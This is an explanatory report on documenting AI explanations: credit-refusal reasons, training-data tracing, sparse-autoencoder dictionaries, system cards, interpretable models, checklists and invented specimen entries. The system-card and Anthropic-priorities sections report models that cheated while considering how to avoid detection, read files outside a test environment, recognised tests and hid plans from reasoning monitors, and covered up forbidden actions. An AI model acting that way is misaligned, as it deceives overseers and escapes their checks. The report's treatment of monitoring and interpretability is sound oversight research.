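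In a 2022 circular, the Bureau stated that lenders cannot use the complexity of their algorithms to excuse vague reasons. It noted that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. This position is more demanding than any of the documentation templates because it concerns whether the stated reasons are correct.

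A refusal letter lists only the factors that counted most against the applicant, by the lender's chosen comparison. Paying off some debt wouldn't necessarily lead to an approval. The applicant also can't check the list, because the letter doesn't have to include the points, the averages or the comparison group. A supplier documenting a credit model for a bank could provide all three.

### Training text: OLMoTrace

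The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, provides the best public example for training data. It publishes both its OLMo language models and their training data. In April 2025 it released OLMoTrace, which shows users where parts of a model's reply appear word for word in that data. The tool searches trillions of tokens in seconds.

The tool works in four steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the reply that appear verbatim somewhere in the training data.
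2. Keep those that are long and made of rarer words, since everyone writes "on the other hand".
3. Retrieve a handful of training documents that contain each stretch.
4. Rank the documents with BM25 by how well they match the user's question and the whole reply.

The speed comes from an index, prepared in advance, that lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. To look up a phrase, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase and repeats. For four trillion tokens, this takes about 42 steps.

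If an OLMo model advised a user to check with a pharmacist before mixing ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets, OLMoTrace might highlight half the sentence and show a patient leaflet containing the same words. The user could open the leaflet, see who wrote it and read the rest of the advice. Ai2 recommends the tool for such fact-checking and for finding out whether a phrase or calculation that looks original is in the training data.

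Ai2 warns users not to interpret the matched documents as causes of the reply or as citations that support it. A document can contain the same false statement as the reply, and the tool will miss any document from which the model learned a fact if the reply states that fact in different words.

OLMoTrace supports the modest claim that a given text was in the training data, which anyone with the data can confirm. Few developers could let outsiders check even this. Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Fable 5.1 as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, so an outsider would have to ask the company whether a passage was in it.

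### Dictionaries for others to use: Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope releases are closer to research tools than to explanations of how the models work. The first, in August 2024, contained more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, including one for every layer of the two smaller models. Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025, covered the Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters and added transcoders.

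Google DeepMind published the trained autoencoders with measurements of how well they work. One measurement is how much worse the model predicts text when a layer's activations are replaced with the autoencoder's reconstruction. If the loss goes from 2.0 to 2.1, the dictionary has left out something the model uses. This measurement supports a claim about reconstruction, and the controlled tests showed that dictionaries with partly random directions can also reconstruct activations reasonably well.

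The autoencoders come without names for their entries, but the website Neuronpedia displays many entries with labels that a language model wrote. A label such as "medical advice" is that model's interpretation of the entry and may be wrong.

The releases let outsiders test other people's claims about the model. Because Google publishes the Gemma parameters, a sceptic can load the same dictionary, switch an entry off and see what changes. Much of the criticism of sparse autoencoders came from researchers working on Gemma in this way. A hospital could not use the releases to find out why Gemma recommended a particular drug.

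*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the team's year-long move away from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks. The team now chooses problems that matter directly for AI safety and measures its progress by experiment. The post appeared in the same month as the company's Gemma Scope 2. The two are compatible, because a dictionary of features can help researchers find leads even if it never fully explains the network.

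### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic uses internal concepts to support claims about its own models, as in the system card it published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of that card, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations about two thirds of the way through the network. The autoencoder's labelled entries included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

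The researchers used gradients to find the entries that mattered for a given action. If an entry is active at strength 2 and the score for the next word rises by 0.3 per unit of strength, the entry's estimated contribution is 0.6. This estimate has the same weakness as multiplying an input by its gradient. Switching the entry off and rerunning the model would give the actual effect.

The labels also need careful reading. An entry called "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" marks a pattern that responds to passages with that theme, so it could be active because the model is processing a story about shame. Training a dictionary does not distinguish concepts the model applies to itself from concepts that only occur in the text. The dictionary also came from a snapshot of the model taken during post-training. If the model changed afterwards, the labels would need rechecking, as Dingeto's experiments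 with probes suggest.

A document of this kind can contain errors in even simple facts about provenance. A day after publishing the card, Anthropic removed a quotation it had attributed to Mythos Preview but which came from Claude Opus 4.6. It recorded the correction in a changelog, so readers of the original version can see what changed.

Anthropic also uses natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text. In one case Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the text suggested that the model was internally considering how to avoid detection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same tool in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found signs that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. This matters for the other results in a system card because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in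 ordinary use.

These descriptions can be false, so the researchers checked their case studies by other means, such as changing the prompt or using a different interpretability method.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts the white-box analyses in a section on the reliability of its alignment assessment, which examines whether a model acts as its developer intends. The analyses fill pages 127 to 131 of a document with more than 200 pages. The placement makes sense because Anthropic is using the model's internals to check whether its behavioural tests can be trusted, rather than to explain why a user received a certain answer.

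In the executive summary, Anthropic bases its main alignment findings on automated audits of the model's behaviour, monitoring of its use inside the company, and an outside tester's report that the model had exploited a flaw to read files beyond its test environment. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests. The summary mentions no finding from the model's internals. Readers could follow the case for these conclusions without the white-box pages, which serve as a check on them.

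One item in that summary helps explain why Anthropic wants such a check. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models the company had tested at controlling what it writes in its extended thinking, the reasoning text it produces before an answer, and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If a model can keep its plans out of its written reasoning, overseers who read only that text may miss them.

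A newer pair of models followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so after only ten weeks the September card no longer described the company's best model.

Outsiders cannot repeat the white-box work on any Claude model, because Anthropic does not release the parameters. They can read about the method, try it on open models and judge whether the reasoning is coherent, but they must rely on Anthropic, or any evaluators it gives access to, for the results. With Gemma, by contrast, the public has the model and the tools but few finished claims to test.

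### Models that need no separate explanation

All these documents add an explanation to a model that people can't follow directly. In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that for high-stakes decisions developers should instead build models that people can read.

One argument is that an explanation which differs from the model must sometimes be wrong about it. If a simple surrogate agrees with a credit model on 90% of applicants, its explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and applicants cannot tell which group they are in. If the surrogate agreed every time, the bank could use it and discard the original. This argument is strongest against surrogates such as LIME. It does not apply to exact Shapley values, which are not meant to imitate the model, though they can still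 be criticized for leaving out most of what the model does.

She also claims that the opaque model is often no more accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features such as age or income. She points to a list of three rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool whose workings are secret.

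Equal accuracy does not make either tool good enough to use in court. But publishing the rules lets people argue about them, and anyone can see that the first rule treats young men differently from young women of the same age. A bar chart of attribution scores for one defendant could easily obscure this difference.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released anonymised records of people who had applied for credit against their homes, and invited teams to build an opaque model and explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted a readable model instead. It grouped the features into small sub-scores, such as one for missed payments, and combined these into an overall risk. They reported accuracy close to that of the best opaque models they had tried. One dataset can't show whether readable models are accurate enough for all lending, but the result puts the burden of proof on a supplier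 who says that an opaque model is necessary.

People can also use a readable model to answer questions that attribution leaves open. The toy loan model is small enough to publish in full, so anyone could work out that if one of the applicant's two missed payments was a clerical error, the score would rise from 0.1 to 0.45 and the bank would still refuse the loan. If debts also fell from 0.6 to 0.5 of income, the score would reach 0.52 and the bank would lend. The applicant could not have worked out either figure from the Shapley scores of −0.21 and −0.49.

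People can fail to understand a model that is simple enough to read, as the apartment-price experiments showed with a linear model of eight features. Rudin's approach is also less useful when the inputs are raw pixels or text. She and others have built image models that compare parts of a picture with parts of known examples, but nobody has written a list of rules that can hold a conversation.

Guide Labs, a San Francisco company, is trying to extend the idea to language models. Its co-founder Julius Adebayo led the experiments that tested saliency maps by randomising model weights. In 2026 it released Steerling-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In its technical account, Guide Labs claims that it can trace any part of the model's output to the prompt, to concepts inside the model and to the training data.

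Guide Labs describes a design that builds concepts into the network during training, whereas a sparse autoencoder is used to find them afterwards. The network converts its internal state into strengths for concepts that the developers named, strengths for other concepts discovered during training, and a remainder that fits neither group. The score for each candidate word is the sum of the contributions from these three parts. For the word "pharmacist", a named concept for drug safety might add 2.0, a discovered concept 0.6 and the remainder 0.4, for a total of 3.0. Removing the drug-safety concept from the sum would lower the score by exactly 2.0.

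That exactness is an advantage over a dictionary trained on a finished model, which always fails to reproduce part of the activation. But the sum covers only the last step and does not show how the network detected the drug-safety concept. A named concept can also respond to more than its name suggests. If nearly all the developers' examples of drug safety come from formal leaflets, the concept may respond partly to formal writing, and its contribution of 2.0 would include the effect of both. Discovered concepts still need labels, with the difficulties described earlier.

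The remainder deserves as much attention as the concepts. Guide Labs says that most of a typical prediction passes through the concepts, but the remainder can still decide individual predictions. If two candidate words' scores differ by 0.1 and the remainder favours one of them by 0.4, the named concepts do not explain the choice.

The claimed link to training data needs separate evidence. A sum that connects concepts to words cannot show which documents the model learned a concept from, or whether it would have learned the same thing without them. To show that, Guide Labs would need to run the retraining tests used for other influence methods, which are expensive for an 8-billion-parameter model. The results come from the company itself, and a fair comparison would be with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data.

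### What Anthropic's interpretability team now relies on

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a change of direction at Anthropic, the laboratory that has published the most internal evidence about its own models. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how those components produce behaviour. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

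Lindsey's reasons concern the limits of reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led to each case, and Lindsey expects the models' activations to help explain it.

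Tools that translate activations into text have advanced the most, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on them in production. Most of the specific claims in these descriptions failed the checks in the controlled tests, but such errors are more acceptable in a monitor than in a published explanation. If a description mentions concealment, someone can check the transcript, rerun the model and dismiss the alarm if it was false. A missed warning is harder to recover from, because no one knows to look. Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

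## How to write the entry: checklists and a worked example

A developer who publishes an explanation of a model has to describe both the method, which works the same way on any model, and the results it gave for that model. For feature attribution, researchers have published one scheme for describing the method and another for describing the results.

### Saliency cards

Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Cards*, proposed a short structured document for attribution methods, which they call saliency methods. They drew its ten attributes from 25 papers on methods and 33 evaluations, and sorted them into three groups:

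- **Methodology.** Whether the method gives the same result every time, how much depends on settings the user chooses, whether it needs access to the model's internals, how much computation it takes, and how easily someone can explain what a score means.
- **Sensitivity.** Whether the scores respond to meaningful changes in the input, the label and the model.
- **Perceptibility.** Whether the picture highlights only the features that matter, and whether what viewers see matches the scores.

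Dependence on settings matters for X-rays because dark pixels can mark a fracture, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would assign them no importance. A radiologist who knew that the method depends heavily on its baseline could ask the software vendor which one it used.

Boggust and colleagues tried the cards in interviews with nine people, including machine-learning researchers, a computational biologist and the radiologist. The eight who had used attribution methods had chosen them mostly because they were popular. With the cards, they ranked the attributes by what their work required, and their priorities conflicted. The biologist wanted maps with few highlighted features, because colleagues would otherwise have to check interactions between hundreds of amino acids. One method developer wanted fuller maps, to avoid missing a feature the model should not be using.

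The interviews suggest that saliency cards helped people describe their needs better. The interviews did not test whether anyone chose a better method as a result, and four of the nine participants came from the researchers' professional network. A saliency card also describes a method in general. A reader could learn from a SHAP card that the baseline matters, but not which baseline the bank's supplier chose.

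### Ten items for one set of scores

Sarpong and Commey's checklist covers the particular scores. The right-hand column gives an example of a misreading that each item can prevent.

| Item | What the developer states | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The model, its training data, the output number explained, and whether the scores are for one input or many | Taking a change in log-odds for a change in probability |
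| 2. Features and display | What counts as a feature, and whether the chart shows signed, absolute or smoothed scores | Taking a feature that counted against the prediction for one that supported it |
| 3. Baseline | The reference input, or the set of inputs and its size | Assuming a comparison with the average applicant when the baseline was all zeros |
| 4. Value function | How the method fills in absent features | Concluding that the model uses a feature that is only correlated with one it uses |
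| 5. Path or sampling | The route from baseline to input, or how the method picks subsets | Treating a difference between two methods as a mistake by one of them |
| 6. Axioms | Which properties hold with these settings | Adding up LIME scores and expecting the model's output |
| 7. Approximation | Number of samples, random seeds and estimated error | Ranking two features whose scores differ only by chance |
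| 8. Sanity check | What happened when the developer randomised the model or the labels | Taking an outline of a bird for evidence of what the network learned |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | At least one measurement of each | Trusting scores because they look plausible, or assuming that similar applicants get similar ones |
| 10. Known failure modes | Which known problems could affect this case | Treating the split between two correlated features as settled |

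Sarpong and Commey fill in the checklist for an invented credit model, a tree ensemble with 14 input columns. The completed entry is only one paragraph long, so length is not a good reason to omit items. Under item 10, they warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, which affects how the method divides attribution between them.

Their example also has two gaps. They report no sampling error because TreeSHAP is exact, but it is exact only for their baseline, a sample of 1,000 training records. If the model's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 1,000 records has a standard error of about 0.006, which could reorder features with nearly equal scores. Item 9 also calls for measurements of both faithfulness and stability, but they report only faithfulness.

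A developer who reports a faithfulness measurement should also explain the measurement. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) offers a template with fields for what a test measures, what it assumes, when it fails, and how a poor explanation could still score well. Its worked example is the deletion test, scored by the area under the output curve. The paper describes a rapid fall in the output as a high score, but a rapid fall makes the area smaller. The template has no field for whether a higher or lower score is better, and an entry should include one.

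### Stating which conclusions hold

Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of claim that appear in published applied work but that attribution scores do not support without strong extra assumptions: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its score, and that one feature matters more than another for the real-world phenomenon. A developer could complete all ten items and still leave readers free to draw any of these conclusions.

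Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, argue that the provider should work out which conclusions hold and tell the reader. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a similar recommendation for AI test results in general. In Günther and colleagues' main example, a model refuses a loan and the bank advises the applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. Their card adds that this advice holds for any larger amount, but only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Someone who followed the original advice but opened both accounts might be refused again.

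The SHAP card is for a doctor using a model of heart disease. For each of the 50 patients most similar to the doctor's patient, the provider varies one feature, such as age, keeps the rest fixed, and records how the prediction changes. The card shows the range of these changes next to the SHAP scores. In one example, the scores for age rose among older patients, yet raising the patient's own age lowered the predicted risk because the scores of other features also changed. A wide range is a sign that the doctor should not read the effect of age from the scores.

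Günther and colleagues have not yet tested the cards with users. They suggest that the cards could help with Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer. The bank could use the supplier's card to write its letter to the applicant.

### Reporting influence and internal concepts

No equivalent checklist seems to exist for training-instance influence. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest proposal, in which writers, publishers, AI companies and users negotiate how a chatbot should credit its sources. The parties first identify who has a stake in a particular use, then agree on what crediting should achieve, and finally specify what to credit, by what criterion and in what order.

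The criterion could be that the output resembles a text, that the text influenced the model, or merely that the company used the text at some stage. An influence entry also needs to distinguish between these, because a company can use a patient leaflet without the leaflet influencing the model or resembling its output. Wührl and colleagues suggest listing the oldest of several matching sources first, so that nobody gains by making copies. That may be fair to writers, but readers could mistake the list for a ranking by influence. The framework is meant for negotiation, so it has no items for a method's settings or accuracy.

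Other work on influence supplies some of the missing items. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) breaks any influence claim into the behaviour explained, the training data credited and the measure used. Deng and colleagues trace part of the error in influence scores to mismatches between the formula and the actual training. A developer who kept the training log can reproduce the batches, data order and learning rates. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, show that some examples change how much a model's outputs vary between training runs without necessarily changing the average, so the average alone can miss their effect.

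*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a checklist for internal concepts. It reviews 138 studies and grades the evidence for different kinds of claim. A label has weak support if it rests only on selected passages that activate the dictionary entry, moderate support if it predicts activity on unseen passages, and stronger support if it also holds up on near misses. The review also records each study's model version, layer, data and method of intervention. In one comparison it discusses, a simple steering method scored 84.5 and a dictionary-based one 42.3, but the two worked at different layers, so the dictionary may not explain the whole gap.

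Interventions need a further control, because a dictionary never rebuilds an activation perfectly. Suppose an activation measures 5 along some direction and the dictionary rebuilds it as 4.6. Switching off an entry that contributes 2 lowers the rebuilt value to 2.6. Inserting 2.6 into the model therefore lowers the activation by 2.4, of which 0.4 is the dictionary's error. Subtracting 2 from the original 5 removes only the entry's contribution.

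Even a clean intervention can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case, found by Makelov and co-authors, in which the edited direction had two parts. One tracked the concept but had no effect on the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed a signal from the first part to the second, so it changed the answer through a pathway the model did not normally use.

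The items below draw on this work and on what the methods require. No standards body or research group has adopted them.

| What to state | Influence | Internal concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The output explained, and what a positive score means | Whether the model represents the concept, or the concept also affects the output |
| Material searched | Which training stages, and what share of each | The text used to train the dictionary and to label its entries |
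| Settings | Loss function, optimiser, learning rates, data order, damping | Layer, dictionary size, number of active entries, and scaling of the entries' directions |
| Randomness | Number of training runs, and whether the scores describe the released model or an average one | Number of dictionaries trained, and how often the entry reappeared |
| Check | Retraining without the top-ranked examples, and without random ones | Near misses for the label, a partly random dictionary, and an intervention that keeps the rebuilding error |

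The scaling matters because a strength of 2 means nothing unless readers know the length of the direction it multiplies.

### A specimen entry for a loan model

This entry is for the toy loan model, so anyone can check its arithmetic by hand. All names and figures in it are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question answered | How much do the applicant's debts and missed payments each account for the gap between their score and that of someone with neither? |
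| Model version | LoanScore 2.1, released 3 November 2026. Inputs: debts as a share of yearly income, and number of missed payments. Output: a score, with a pass mark of 0.5. |
| Method and settings | Exact Shapley values from all four combinations of features. Absent features take the baseline values of no debts and no missed payments. |
| Result | The applicant (debts 0.6, two missed payments) scores 0.10 and the baseline 0.80. Debts account for −0.21 and missed payments for −0.49. |
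| Checks | A second analyst recomputed both scores from the model's outputs and got the same figures. Varying debts from 0.58 to 0.62 moved the score for debts between −0.20 and −0.22, and the score for missed payments between −0.48 and −0.49. |
| What would change the decision | The model approves applicants with no missed payments and debts up to 102% of income, one missed payment and debts up to 52%, or two and debts up to 2%. |
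| Where the artefact is kept | Code, baseline and outputs are in the supplier's archive, in the folder for version 2.1. The bank's auditors have access. |
| Readings not supported | That paying off a little debt would raise the score in proportion. That missed payments cause borrowers to default. That other applicants' scores would divide in the same way. That the model is fair to different age groups. |

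The entry has no weight-randomisation test. Its scores are sums and differences of four model outputs, so they are unlikely to reflect the input alone, as some saliency maps do. Leaving out the test would be a serious flaw in an entry for an image model.

The limits on debts are probably the most useful line for the applicant. The supplier found them without Shapley values, by solving for the pass mark, which is easy with two inputs. With 30, the supplier could instead report a smaller region around one suggested change, as Günther and colleagues do.

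In the result field, "Missed payments were the main reason for the refusal" would be an overclaim. A supportable sentence would be "Compared with an applicant who has no debts and no missed payments, missed payments account for 0.49 of the 0.70 drop in score." The entry needs to state the comparison because a different baseline can reverse the ranking. Compared with an applicant who has no debts and one missed payment, and who also scores 0.80, debts account for about 0.39 of the drop and missed payments for about 0.32.

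### A specimen entry for a small language model

The second entry covers a health chatbot that a developer fine-tuned from an existing open model. Its names and figures are also invented.

| Field | Training-instance influence | Internal concept |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Which fine-tuning examples most raise the chance that the chatbot recommends a pharmacist when asked about taking two medicines together? | Does one dictionary entry respond to questions about taking two medicines together, and does it affect that recommendation? |
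| Model version | HealthChat 1.3, with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 20,000 questions and answers | The same |
| Method and settings | EK-FAC scores for the log-odds of "pharmacist" at a fixed point in the reply, averaged over 40 questions. Positive scores mean that an example raises the log-odds. Training used AdamW and two passes over the data. The search covered all fine-tuning examples and no pretraining data. | TopK sparse autoencoder at layer 12, with 16,384 entries of unit length, 32 active at a time. Entry 4071, labelled "taking two medicines together". |
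| Checks and results | Average probability of "pharmacist" over five training runs: 0.81 with all the data, 0.80 without 200 random examples, 0.52 without the 200 top-ranked ones. The standard deviation was at most 0.03 in each group. Accuracy on unrelated questions changed by less than one point. | The label predicted activity correctly on 83% of 200 unseen passages, half of them near misses about a single medicine. With a partly random dictionary, the best label managed 68%. Suppressing the entry in the released model lowered the probability from 0.82 to 0.66, and an equally large change in a random direction lowered it to 0.81. Two of three other dictionaries had a matching entry. |
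| Where the artefact is kept | The scores and record numbers are in a restricted archive. The public card gives totals by source. | The dictionary, test questions and code are public. |
| Readings not supported | That pretraining played no part. That each of the 200 examples mattered. That their order is meaningful. | That the chatbot understands drug interactions. That this entry is the only route to the recommendation. That its advice is correct. |

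Removing the top-ranked 1% of examples lowered the probability by 0.29, while removing a random 1% lowered it by 0.01. This is good evidence that the top-ranked examples mattered as a group. Other fine-tuning examples or the original open model could account for the remaining 0.52, and this experiment cannot separate the two.

A developer could summarise the results for the internal concept as "On 40 questions about taking two medicines together, suppressing entry 4071 lowered the average probability of recommending a pharmacist from 0.82 to 0.66." The evidence does not support the broader claim "The chatbot understands drug interactions and uses this knowledge to give safe advice." The chatbot could recognise that a question names two medicines without knowing whether they interact, and none of the checks tested whether its advice was safe.

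The influence column requires at least 15 training runs, which is feasible for a small fine-tuned model. A developer who cannot do that many can still publish the list, as long as they enter "none" in the check field and describe the result only as a ranking by EK-FAC.

### What to withhold

If the bank published the past loans that most influenced a refusal, it would reveal other people's debts and defaults. Removing their names may not protect them, because influence scores tend to be high for records the model fits badly, and these are often unusual enough for someone to recognise. In Koh and Liang's hospital data, the most influential records for a misclassified child were those of just four children.

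The public card can instead give totals by source, year or type of record, with very small groups merged. Auditors can inspect individual records under an agreement that protects the people in them. The developer should assign each record a random number so that auditors can find it. A code computed from a name and date of birth is unsafe, because anyone who knows the formula can compute codes for people they suspect are in the data.

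The developer usually has to link influence scores to records of where the data came from. According to *Traceprop* (2026), the common influence tools do not connect to such records, and the tools that track data's origins do not produce influence scores.

The other kinds of artefact can also contain personal data. A SHAP baseline drawn from training records contains real applicants' data, and a saved explanation file may include it. The fixed baseline in the loan entry avoids this. Dictionary entries often come with the passages that activate them most, and in a health chatbot's data those could be private conversations. The developer can write new passages, measure the entry's activity on them and publish those passages instead.

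When a developer withholds records, outsiders have to trust the developer or an auditor. The card should therefore state which records are withheld and who has seen them.

### What to redo after an update

A small update to the model can make an entry wrong. The single training step on a repaid loan changed one parameter of the toy model from −0.7 to −0.52. That step would also change the applicant's Shapley values from −0.21 and −0.49 to about −0.16 and −0.36.

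| What changed | Feature attribution | Influence | Internal concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trained the model further or replaced it | Recompute the scores and repeat the checks | Recompute the scores and repeat the removal test | Test the labels and interventions again, and retrain the dictionary if it rebuilds activations worse |
| The developer deleted a person's record but did not retrain | Replace the baseline if it contained the record | Delete the record from the stored list, and note that the model still reflects it | Delete any passage taken from the record |
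| The bank moved the pass mark | Keep the scores, but recompute what would change the decision | No change | No change |
| The explanation software changed | Rerun saved cases and compare | Rerun saved cases and compare | Rerun saved cases and compare |

Amironesei and Dunietz note that records of the personal data in a dataset help an organisation remove that data and plan the move between versions. For an interpretability artefact, the developer needs to know both which files contain a person's record and which model learned from it.

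Much of the necessary information is available only during training. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*. They recommend documenting development as it happens, because details are hard to reconstruct later. For example, an influence score can be impossible to reproduce if the random seed is lost or the order of the data wasn't recorded. Winecoff and Bogen also recommend documenting each stage when a model is trained in several. For the chatbot, this means recording the exact version of the open model the developer started from.

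Old entries should stay available, with their dates and version numbers. If the bank uses LoanScore 2.1 to refuse someone a loan in November and they complain in March, after the bank has moved to version 2.2, they need the explanation for version 2.1. The supplier has to keep that model as well as its documentation, or nobody will be able to check the explanation.
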